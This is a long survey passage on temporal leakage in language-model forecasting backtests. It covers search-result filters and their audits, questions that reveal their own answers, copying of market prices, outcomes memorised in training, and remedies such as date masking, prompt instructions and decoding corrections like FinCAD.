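To test the reviewer, Wang and colleagues had it assess 3,087 pages twice, once with the low reasoning effort used in the actual runs and once with high effort. The decisions agreed for 95.7% of the pages. The reviewer passed 14 pages (0.5%) at low effort but judged at high effort that they leaked later information. No human checked the pages, and the same model made both decisions and could have repeated its mistakes, so the test measures consistency more than accuracy.

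### OracleProto's filter and its human check

Ma and colleagues also hide the question and the answer from their filter, but their rule is much stricter. They drop any result that mentions an event after the forecast date, even if the event is only scheduled or speculated about. They also drop a result if the filter is uncertain or returns no valid verdict.

In the four-model comparison, the filter kept only 40% to 43% of the search results. The removed results presumably included many real leaks, but the rule also excludes fixture lists, release schedules and expert predictions, which are some of the most useful evidence for a forecast. The filter also makes plain mistakes. On a question about the nominees for the 2026 Hugo Awards, it removed a page from September 2025 because it classified the page as later than the forecast date in April 2026.

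Ma and colleagues audited the filter by drawing 10,000 results at random from those it had kept in the main test. A second model, GPT 6.1 Sol, flagged 137 of them (1.37%) for stating something that happened after the forecast date. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had not flagged.

Finding no leaks in 1,000 makes a rate above about 0.3% unlikely, though there could still be some among the other 8,863. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 more leaks in the whole sample and a total rate of about 1.7%. The audit therefore gives a fairly reliable estimate of what the filter missed, but it did not measure how much good evidence the filter removed.

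A content filter also cannot correct a forecast date that is too late. The recorded resolution date for a question about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix was 8 June, so the filter accepted pages dated up to 7 June. A race report from 7 June named all three drivers. GPT-5.3 Codex found the report in one configuration and answered correctly in all three attempts. In another configuration, it did not search and got no credit.

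Other projects found similar rates of leakage, but with weaker checks. Murphy's figure of 1.5% relies on a second model's judgments, which no human confirmed. By those judgments, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also dropped 30% of the harmless results (577). In one example Murphy gives, for a question with a forecast date in March 2025, the filter dropped a page about typical June weather in Dijon because it mistook a mention of June 2025 for an actual observation.

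*AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses a model to review search results after the forecast instead of before it, and estimates that about 1.65% of results leak. It recalculated its scores without the forecasts the model had flagged, and concluded that leakage did not materially affect performance. Roughly 80% of the removed forecasts had no leak. Wrong flags at this stage remove some questions from the test but do not change what the agent reads. They can still change the mix of questions if the model flags some topics more often than others.

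### From a rate per page to a rate per question

A leak rate between 1% and 2% sounds negligible, but an agent reads many results for each question and one leak can be enough to reveal the outcome. If each result leaks with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* results leaks is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For Ma and colleagues' rate of 1.37%, this gives:

| Results the agent reads | Chance of at least one leak |
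|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 75% |

In the four-model comparison, the filter left about seven results per attempt, so at this rate roughly one attempt in eleven would include a leak. In searches without a content filter, El Lahib and colleagues found later information on a third of the pages from Google, and nearly every question had at least one such page.

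In Murphy's audit, the agent saw 1,377 results on 76 questions, about 18 per question, and 21 of these results were flagged. If the flagged results had been spread at random, as the formula assumes, about 24% of the questions would have had at least one. The actual share was 18.4%, or 14 questions, because some questions had several. The formula tends to overstate the risk because a widely reported outcome appears on many pages.

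Even when the filter's error rate stays the same, the risk of exposure rises with the number of results an agent receives. In FABench's runs with screened web search, Claude Opus 5.5 made three searches per question and received about 27 screened results, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 25 searches and received about 205. If 0.5% of these results leaked, the formula gives a 13% chance of exposure for Claude and 64% for DeepSeek. Both figures are too high, because the same pages often come up again in later searches, but DeepSeek's risk is still higher.

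Seeing later information does not necessarily improve a forecast. Ma and colleagues counted any later fact as a leak, even if it was irrelevant to the question. If missed leaks had helped much in FABench, DeepSeek should have gained more than Claude from the screened web over the leak-free archive. On the questions that every model answered in all settings, the gains were almost identical, at 0.90 and 0.88 points on the Brier Index. Both gains are uncertain by more than a point either way, so this comparison could miss a small effect, but it shows no sign of a large one.

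## How can the test questions give away their own answers?

The way researchers select and word test questions can give away the outcome, even when filters and archives limit the documents a model can read.

### Questions that could only have resolved one way

Paleka and colleagues explain what they call logical leakage with a question that was reasonable to ask in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in September 2022, so a researcher could have included the question in a 2025 backtest, with "no" as the answer. Nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before April 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can therefore conclude that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health.

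They compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because nobody could be sure of a "no" until 2040.

The same reasoning applies to any question that can resolve early in only one direction. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as a "yes", so if a researcher keeps only resolved questions, every one of this kind with a deadline still ahead will be a "yes". For questions about whether something will last until a certain date, like the one about the Queen, the early answer is always "no".

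Suppose a hundred questions from 2024 ask whether events will happen by the end of 2030, and ten of those events have happened by now. Only the questions about these ten have resolved, so only they enter the backtest. A forecaster who gave each event a sensible probability of 0.3 gets a Brier score of 0.49 on them, much worse than the score from always answering 0.5. A forecaster who notices the deadlines and answers 1 every time gets a perfect score.

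Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, without removing those that might not have resolved by then. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early and needed no forecasting. The share was at least 10% in the dataset of Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024. (PROPHET has since moved to Polymarket questions that resolved in January 2025, so the 10% does not describe its current version.)

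These shares can matter when scores are close. Answering 3.8% of the questions perfectly would improve a forecaster's average score of 0.2 by about 0.008, and answering 10% perfectly would improve it by 0.02. The FiveThirtyNine bot and the Metaculus crowd were less than 0.005 apart. But a model gains this much only if it detects that the test is a backtest and infers the right answers from that, and Paleka and colleagues do not show that any model did.

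It is still common to select only questions that have already resolved. Lu and Zhang, for example, used 500 ForecastBench questions that all had a final resolution. Only 15% of them resolved "yes", so questions that resolved "yes" early do not dominate the set, though it may include some.

FABench seems to have the problem too. Wang and colleagues included 33 Polymarket questions, all of which had to resolve by 16 September 2026. One example they give is "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" By 16 September, two weeks before its deadline, this market could only have resolved "yes". A model would need information about the 16 September rule to deduce this, but the rule favours models that lean towards "yes" even without that information. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, had another clue if it had access to its own name. Of FABench's 287 questions, 111 ask whether an event will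 happen by a deadline, and the problem mainly concerns those with deadlines after mid-September.

PROPHET selects questions in a second way that depends on the outcome. Tao, Bai and colleagues estimate how strongly each news article supports the correct answer, then remove questions without enough support. They want to exclude questions that nobody could have answered from the available news. But this also tends to remove questions on which the news supported the wrong answer, which a live forecaster cannot avoid.

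### Questions written from the news

Researchers can have a language model write new questions from news reports instead of collecting old ones. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) built Daily Oracle this way, with 31,510 questions based on news from 2020 to 2024. For each suitable article, a model wrote two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions that the article answered. A model then scored every question on seven criteria, including whether it leaked information, and the researchers kept those that got at least 13 of 14 points.

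One question in the set is whether, in early November 2024, someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit. Before the event, a sensible forecaster would have put the probability close to zero, because so many details all had to come true. Someone who knows that the questions come from news reports would answer "yes", because nobody would have thought to ask about that address unless a body had been found there.

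News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions based on them contain far more unusual events than a forecaster would meet in practice. For example, a newspaper may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but it will not report that schools in Washington are staying open. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, although they acknowledge that this is subjective.

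Dai and colleagues tried to balance the answers by asking for one "yes" and one "no" question per article. This prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "yes", but the wording can still hint at the answer. For example, one "no" question was whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". People rarely phrase a question this way unless they already have Cohen in mind as the answer.

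Writing questions from the news also leaves out many events that forecasters would have asked about. For example, a forecaster in 2024 could have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company shut down early that year, the correct answer would be zero. A model that writes questions from the news of late 2025 is unlikely to generate this question, because newspapers will have mostly stopped writing about the company. The backtest will then contain mostly companies that survived. Researchers who test investment strategies call this problem survivorship bias.

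### How often the answer is in the question

Some generated questions state their own answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a model write about 745,000 questions from 248,321 news articles. These questions ask for a name or a place instead of "yes" or "no". They instructed the model not to reveal the answers. A second model then selected the best question from each article, but over 40% of the selected questions still contained the answer word for word.

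The second model rewrote or rejected these questions, which removed about 90% of the cases, and a simple text search found the rest. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained. To test whether the leaks mattered, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with and without them. The model got better at forecasting when trained on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, but worse when trained on 30,000 questions with the leaks still in, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

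A text search for the answer misses leaks that don't use the answer's words. One sample question asks which politician Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025, and describes the post as newly filled. The question doesn't name Yulia Svyrydenko, the answer, but it reveals that Ukraine is about to get a new prime minister. The model can read news only up to a month before the resolution date, so the question may contain information that none of those articles could.

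Paleka and colleagues measured how much of Daily Oracle a program could answer from such hints. They trained DeBERTa, a 2021 language model far weaker than today's forecasting models, on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones. It received the text of each question (with the options, for multiple choice) but no news articles. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

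| Questions | Accuracy of DeBERTa | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes or no | Over 80% | 50% |
| Daily Oracle, four options | Up to 80% | 25% |
| New questions written with Daily Oracle's method, four options | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus | 55% | 50% |

For the third row, Paleka and colleagues rebuilt Daily Oracle's method with a newer model and better instructions. This made the questions harder to guess, but DeBERTa still got more than twice as many right as it would by chance. DeBERTa did only slightly better than chance on questions that people wrote for Manifold and Metaculus before the outcome.

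The results show that Daily Oracle's questions contain strong hints, but they don't show that large language models use them. DeBERTa learned the hints from thousands of other questions in the same dataset, while a model in an ordinary backtest gets no such training. DeBERTa may also have learned some legitimate patterns, such as which kinds of events are common, though Paleka and colleagues doubt that it did any meaningful forecasting.

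Hints in the wording also matter less for Dai and colleagues' main finding, that models were less accurate on more recent events. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% between January 2020 and December 2024. Hints can raise accuracy throughout this period, but they would not explain the decline.

### Keeping hindsight out of the questions

For logical leakage, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The researcher then selects questions by their deadline, not by whether they have resolved:

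| Question | Answer that can come early | Fair to use from |
|---|---|---|
| Will Starship lift off before 1 May 2023? | Yes | 1 May 2023 |
| Will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100? | No | April 2026 |
| Will UK growth for April to June 2026 exceed 0.6%? | Neither | 13 August 2026 |
| Will GPT-6 be released by 30 September 2026? | Yes | 1 October 2026 |
| Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036? | Yes | 1 January 2036 |

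The question about the Queen is therefore free of logical leakage today, although it was not in 2025. (Current models know of her death from training, which is a separate problem.)

The rule excludes many questions, especially those about the distant future. Because the questions must also come after the model's training cutoff, their deadlines often must all fall within a few months. Good results on such questions may not carry over to forecasts several years ahead.

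Hints in the wording need a different remedy, because a question about Omira Street would pass the deadline rule. One solution is to write the questions before anyone knows the answers. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions in September and October 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. The topics came from news articles, as in the work of Dai and colleagues, but these articles could not reveal the outcomes. Only 29.1% of the questions resolved "yes", close to the share of roughly 30% on Metaculus. However, the researchers had to wait more than three months for the results.

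FABench tries to write questions after the event as if nobody knew the outcome. For regular publications, such as company earnings and economic statistics, an AI agent looks for upcoming releases in calendars published before the forecast date. A template then turns each release into a question, and a fixed rule sets the threshold:

| Type of question | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Official statistics | Latest first-published figure before the forecast date |
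| Central banks | Interest rate in force on the forecast date |
| Company earnings | Midpoint of the company's own guidance, or last year's earnings per share if there is none |
| Financial markets | Closing price on 30 June |
| Weather | Same month of 2025, or the official long-term average |
| Film openings | Opening of the preceding film |

One question asks whether Disney's live-action *Moana* will earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, but the rule would have set the same threshold whatever the film earned.

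The calendars also help reduce survivorship bias. Wang and colleagues take companies in a fixed order from lists published before the forecast date, so a company that later gets into trouble is still on the list.

Questions about one-off events, such as elections and product launches, are harder to write because no template covers them. An agent searches older news and calendars for events that were still pending, but the choice of events depends on judgement. A second agent checks that each question was open on the forecast date and reveals no later information.

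Wang and colleagues disclose that the first release did not fully follow this method. Agents wrote questions in two rounds, and in the first they could search the open web and find out what had happened. That round covered geopolitics, sports, culture, weather and some of the health questions, so it produced between 56 and 77 of the 254 questions that agents wrote. In the second round, agents could use only sources dated before 1 July.

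The first round showed no obvious sign of favouring one answer. About 62% of the questions on geopolitics, sports, culture and weather resolved "yes", the same share as for subjects that only the second round covered. But this comparison cannot show whether knowing the outcome affected which events the agents chose or what details they included.

Another remedy is to add a similar question with the opposite answer. Dai and colleagues did a version of this. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) did too, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by slightly changing questions from the news so that they resolved the other way. For the question about the body in Detroit, the added question might name the next block.

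This balances the answers, but both questions still reveal that something happened on Omira Street. A forecaster who knows nothing about the test would give each a probability of about 0.01 and score 0.49 on average, because one of them resolves "yes". Someone who knows how the researchers made the questions can answer 0.5 to both and get a better score, 0.25, without knowing any more about the world.

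### Copying the market

A model can also do well by copying other people's forecasts. If a prediction market gave an event a 70% probability on the forecast date, that price was already public, so a model that uses it has not seen any later information. This is not temporal leakage, and it can happen in live tests too, but the score then measures the traders' skill rather than the model's.

The problem is most serious when researchers compare a model with a crowd whose forecasts it may have copied. In May 2023, Manifold users began betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model could find these forecasts through search or learn them in training. Paleka and colleagues point out that ForecastBench uses the crowd's forecast as the standard for questions that have not yet resolved,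 so a system that looks up the current market price can match the standard without forecasting.

The market price alone can replace a good deal of research. According to Wang and colleagues, the AIA Forecaster project found that giving the price to a model without search closed about 42% of the gap between that model and an agent that did its own searching.

Many tests therefore hide market prices. FABench blocks 14 prediction-market websites, and its instructions forbid the use of market probabilities. A news article that quotes the odds may still get through. ForecastGym's check of the search results, described earlier, can catch such articles.

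Paleka and colleagues propose the opposite. Human forecasters can see the market price before they make a prediction, and their aim is to improve on it. A test could give models the price as well, and count only how much better they do than the market. One way to calculate this is:

edge = Brier score of the market − Brier score of the model

A model that copies the market price has an edge of zero. Suppose the price is 0.7 and the model's forecast is 0.8. If the event happens, the model gains 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, and if it does not, the model loses 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. If the true probability is 0.8, the model gains 0.01 on average, but if it is 0.7, the model loses 0.01 on average. A model that disagrees with the market gains on average only if its probability is closer to the true one.

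In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash once without prices and once in a trading mode, where it could see the market's quotes and buy or sell. Seeing the quotes improved its Brier score by 0.018, because its disagreement with the market fell by about half. In an ordinary ranking, this would look like better forecasting. But its score was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so its edge was negative, and its trades made no significant profit.

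Scoring the edge requires a market price from just before the forecast date, because a later price could leak the outcome. FABench has such prices, taken less than a minute before the cutoff, for only 54 of its 287 questions. Some markets also have very few traders, and a price set by a handful of people is much easier to beat than one set by thousands. The total amount traded on FABench's Polymarket questions ranged from $732 to $40.5 million, with a median of about $10,400.

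## What if the model already learned the outcome in training?

Chronological filters cannot remove what a model learned in training, which can affect even how the model reads an old document. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a model judging the tone of a 2007 housing article. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might rate the article as optimistic, while one whose training data covers the 2008 crash might rate it as negative. The article is genuine and correctly dated, so a chronological filter would not remove it.

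If a model has learned an outcome and then forecasts it correctly, it may have reasoned from earlier evidence or recalled the answer. A wrong forecast is no easier to interpret, because the model may have imitated what people believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, one cannot determine from a model's outputs what it would have predicted if its training had stopped at the forecast date.

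The usual defence is to set the forecast date after the model's training cutoff, but this leaves few questions for the newest models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that comparing several models leaves even fewer, because the questions must come from after the latest of their cutoffs.

### Stated cutoffs are approximate

Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to help researchers design forecasting tests. Paleka and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Mistral, don't publish one.

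Their main example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then gave its cutoff as November 2023 in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. The model now answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. Officials had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the model's official cutoff.

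Paleka and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot confirm this is a leak. The press had discussed a possible visit in October, and the model could have guessed the most likely date. But the first answer suggests that checking a model's cutoff by asking about recent events can mislead, because the model may deny knowledge to match the cutoff it has learned to state.

Developers usually train a model in stages, and the published cutoff date may cover only the first. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) note in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* that Llama 2's general training text ended in September 2022, but its later tuning data ran to July 2023. A researcher who relied on the first date might wrongly treat events from early 2023 as unknown to the model. Paleka and colleagues, however, expect later data on users' preferences to leak only a little information.

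Developers can also give a model newer information after training. For example, the Claude.ai system prompt for a model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025.

The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff, since nobody can train a model on text that does not exist yet. It works as long as the parameters and system prompt do not change after release. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the forecast date. But developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so a forecast date chosen this way may fall close to the release date.

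The release-date rule, which ForecastGym applies, is costly. It would exclude nine of the ten models in FABench.

### Tests for remembered outcomes

One way to detect remembered outcomes is to ask about something that nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa used the Covid-19 pandemic. They gave Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, in which executives discussed results with investors. For each call, they asked what risks the company would face in 2020 and told the model to consider only information up to the call. In 6.8% of the answers, the model mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not exist at the time.

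Later knowledge can also affect an answer more subtly. The term "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers about 2020. When Sarkar and Vafa repeated the test with calls from 2018 and asked about 2019, the share was 2.2%.

In a second test, they gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives and asked who would win. The model picked the right candidate 70% to 80% of the time, even in races with margins between 0.5% and 2%. Economists often treat the winner of a very close election as a matter of chance, so this accuracy suggests that the model remembered results from its training. However, the biographies came from Ballotpedia, and if its editors updated some of them after the election, part of the accuracy could have come from the text instead.

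These tests can reveal leakage but cannot rule it out, since a model that never mentions Covid-19 may remember many other outcomes. They also need a suitable event. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a measure that works for any company and date. They ask the model whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, and tell it to answer "unknown" if it does not recall. The prompt contains no news or financial data. They then read the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer before it produces one:

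lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model predicts a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the date and the company's name and ticker symbol, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

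The measure dropped sharply at the model's training cutoff of December 2023. Its yearly average reached about 0.88 in 2020, but none of the 7,806 queries about 2024 produced a value above 0.0001.

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test whether it does, Gao and colleagues had the same model rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then fitted this equation, which also adjusts for differences between companies and between days:

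next-day return = *a* × rating + *b* × propensity + *c* × (rating × propensity)

If memory improves the ratings, they should predict returns better on days the model remembers, which would make *c* positive. The estimate was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rating one step higher went with a next-day return 0.141 percentage points higher on days with a propensity of 0, and 0.303 points higher on days with a propensity of 1.

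Part of this could have another explanation, because the days a model remembers best are often those with dramatic news, and headlines may matter more on such days. Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction in 2024, as one would expect if memory were the cause. But the propensity hardly varied that year, so the test was unlikely to detect one.

The ratings still predicted 2024 returns, which the model could not have remembered. Memory therefore doesn't fully explain the model's success with headlines, though it seems to have exaggerated that success in the earlier years.

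Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for signs of later knowledge by changing only the dates in a prompt. The two economists at the Bank of Russia gave models real statistics about the US economy, once with the true date and once with an invented one:

| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| "Today" | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Ignore all knowledge after | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
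| Interest rate, growth, inflation | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% |
| Forecast the interest rate for | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |

A model that follows the instruction should give similar forecasts in both cases. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per version for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and did the same for inflation and growth. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed the test on all three indicators.

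The differences were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, the figures were 0.8% growth, 3.7% inflation and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models' responses mostly described these as the start of a recession, but with the 2030 date they focused more on inflation.

This does not necessarily mean that the models used information from after the forecast date. The instruction also excluded the three years before that date, so a model would fail if it remembered the financial stress of early 2008, which any forecaster that November knew about. In a second version, the instruction excluded only knowledge from after the forecast date. All three models failed again, but this version allowed background knowledge of the period, which could also explain the difference.

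Eliseev and Seleznev rarely found clear references to later events in the answers they read. In one answer, Qwen3 was forecasting from August 2008 and cited the sharp fall in oil prices at the end of that year. A model might also react to the year 2030 itself, but when the researchers varied only the future date, the forecasts usually changed much less.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

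If a model could ignore later knowledge on request, researchers could test it on questions from any period. Sarkar and Vafa's instruction had some effect, reducing the share of Llama 2's answers that mentioned "COVID-19" from 12.2% to 6.8%.

How well an instruction works depends on what the model has to ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on three kinds of knowledge:

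| What the model must ignore | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The fact in question | Who is US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A new meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that affected the answer | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, the year originally planned. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic, even though the question does not mention it. Forecasting questions often have this problem, because many later events can affect the outcome.

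Models trained to reason step by step did much better on the third kind of question. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further improvements from prompts that include a recall step, again mostly on these questions.

A model can give the answer expected at an earlier date more easily than it can make a forecast uninfluenced by later events. For example, a model told to answer as of 2018 can remember that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021, reason that the postponement came after 2018, and answer 2020. To give a fair probability, it would have to work out how much everything it knows about later events had influenced its estimate.

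Li and colleagues tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. One group of questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the other after the latest. The table shows the Brier scores, with those of human forecasters from the first two weeks of each question for comparison:

| | Resolved before all cutoffs | Resolved after all cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
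| Human forecasters | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| Models, on average | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Humans found the older and newer questions about equally hard, but the models did far better on the older ones. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of this gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of widely reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

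The models' different training cutoffs allowed another check. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not solve the problem. With this instruction, 98.8% of the explanations from reasoning models did not mention later events. But the gap between old and new questions was 0.097 for these models, compared with 0.067 for the others. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the explanations to find leaks.

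This is compatible with the success of reasoning models on the Olympics question because the two tests measure different things. A reasoning model may be better at working out which answer fits an earlier date, but the outcome may still influence the probability it chooses.

The remaining gap probably overstates how much the models remembered about outcomes. Most of the older questions opened after January 2023, so a model that ignored the instruction could also use ordinary news from before they opened. That news would be legitimate evidence in a backtest with a later forecast date, but using it here would still mean the instruction had failed, because the instruction was supposed to exclude it.

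Lopez-Lira and colleagues found even less effect when they told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010. They asked it whether US economic growth exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter, and it was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were only about five of them.

### Hiding names and dates

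Researchers can also remove details that might trigger a model's recall of the outcome. In finance, they replace company names, places, dates and sometimes numbers with neutral labels. This works only if the model cannot identify the company or period from the remaining text.

Models can often infer which company a text is about, or roughly when it was written, even after names or dates are removed. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. When they also removed product names, it identified 61%. In another test, they removed years and months from 1,000 calls, and GPT-4's guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual years.

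Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked names, numbers, places and dates in executives' opening statements from earnings calls. One statement mentioned a large order, delayed shipments, retail design centres and a change in tax law. GPT-4o identified it as Ethan Allen's call for the first quarter of 2018. Among seven large technology companies, it recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and more than 85% of those from each of the other four. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time.

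These companies are among the most widely covered in the world, so the figures may be lower for others. But a model that cannot name the company may still recognise the industry or the state of the economy and recall what happened next. The text is therefore not proven safe to use just because the model failed to identify the company.

*MemTrial* (2026) tested how hiding dates affects portfolios built by language models. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini's portfolio beat an equal split between investments by 0.13 percentage points per month in the period before the model's cutoff, but trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards. With the dates shown, it was 0.08 points ahead before the cutoff and 0.08 behind afterwards. Hiding the dates therefore did not remove the model's advantage in the earlier period, though changes in the markets could explain some of the difference between the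 two periods.

Masking can also remove information that a forecaster needs. Sarkar and Vafa note that "slow and steady" may mean something different for a manufacturer than for a technology company. Most of the forecasting questions in earlier sections would be impossible to answer sensibly if masked. For example, nobody can sensibly predict an election without knowing the country or the candidates.

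### Subtracting the remembered outcome

Another approach lets the model recall the outcome and then reduces its influence on the answer. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call their version FinCAD. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and higher scores make it more likely to be chosen. FinCAD runs the model twice, once with the financial data for a trading decision and once with only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring up memories. It then combines the scores:

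adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2.0 and "hold" at 1.5 when given the data, but scores them at 3.0 and 1.0 from memory. With α = 0.5, "buy" gets 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5, and "hold" gets 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.75. "Hold" now scores higher because the original lead for "buy" came largely from memory.

To find a good memory prompt for each model, software tries many candidates on up to 200 known share price movements from 2005 to 2015 and keeps the one that best helps the model recall them. α varies by company and date, and rises when the model is more confident about a date than it usually is about that company. This should separate memories of a particular quarter from a general belief that, for example, Nvidia is a strong company.

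Li, Wang and Ma tested FinCAD on simulated trading in five well-known US shares, starting with $100,000 for each. Trading Nvidia from 2010 to 2020, Qwen2.5-14B ended with $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. FinCAD reduced the final amount by an average of 45.4% across the five shares. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, three of the five results did not change and the other two improved slightly.

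A successful correction should change results mainly in the years the model could remember, but this pattern does not prove that FinCAD removed memories. Even without FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B ended with less money than someone who bought and held each of these shares. If it remembered their prices well, it used that knowledge poorly. The shares also rose enormously between 2010 and 2020, so any method that made the model buy less would have reduced its profits.

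Rankings offer a better test. Li, Wang and Ma ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, when trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. If a correction works, the ranking for 2010 to 2020 should become more similar to the one for 2025, when no model could remember the outcomes. They averaged the correlation between the two rankings over all possible groups of seven models:

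| Treatment of the 2010–2020 test | Correlation with the 2025 ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Company names hidden | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

Only FinCAD helped, while hiding names and strengthening the instruction made the old ranking less useful. But the improvement is small and rests on eleven models, one year of later data and one run per model. FinCAD can also damage a model's other abilities. With a fixed α, DeepSeek-7B-Chat's score on a school mathematics test fell by 21.3 percentage points.

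Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models to correct a large one. They train one on the information to forget and the other on information to keep, then adjust the large model's scores by the difference between them:

adjusted score = large model + α × (small "keep" model − small "forget" model)

With this method, Gemma 3 27B recalled significantly fewer of the company takeovers it was meant to forget, and lost almost none of its general ability. But forgetting a list of known takeovers is easier than forgetting everything that happened after a certain date. Merchant and Levy also found that the correction can fail when the small models expect a different answer format from the large one.

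Both methods leave the large model's parameters unchanged, so the model still has the knowledge. They need access to the scores for possible next words, which limits their use with commercial models. Li, Wang and Ma tested FinCAD only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and acknowledge that it removes only part of the bias.

### Models trained only on earlier text

The cleanest remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before the forecast date. Its training data then contains no later outcomes, so researchers don't have to rely on the model to disregard them. Sarkar and Vafa add that the text must also be selected without using later knowledge, which can introduce survivorship bias. For example, a model trained only on old news about companies that still exist could overestimate the prospects of small companies.

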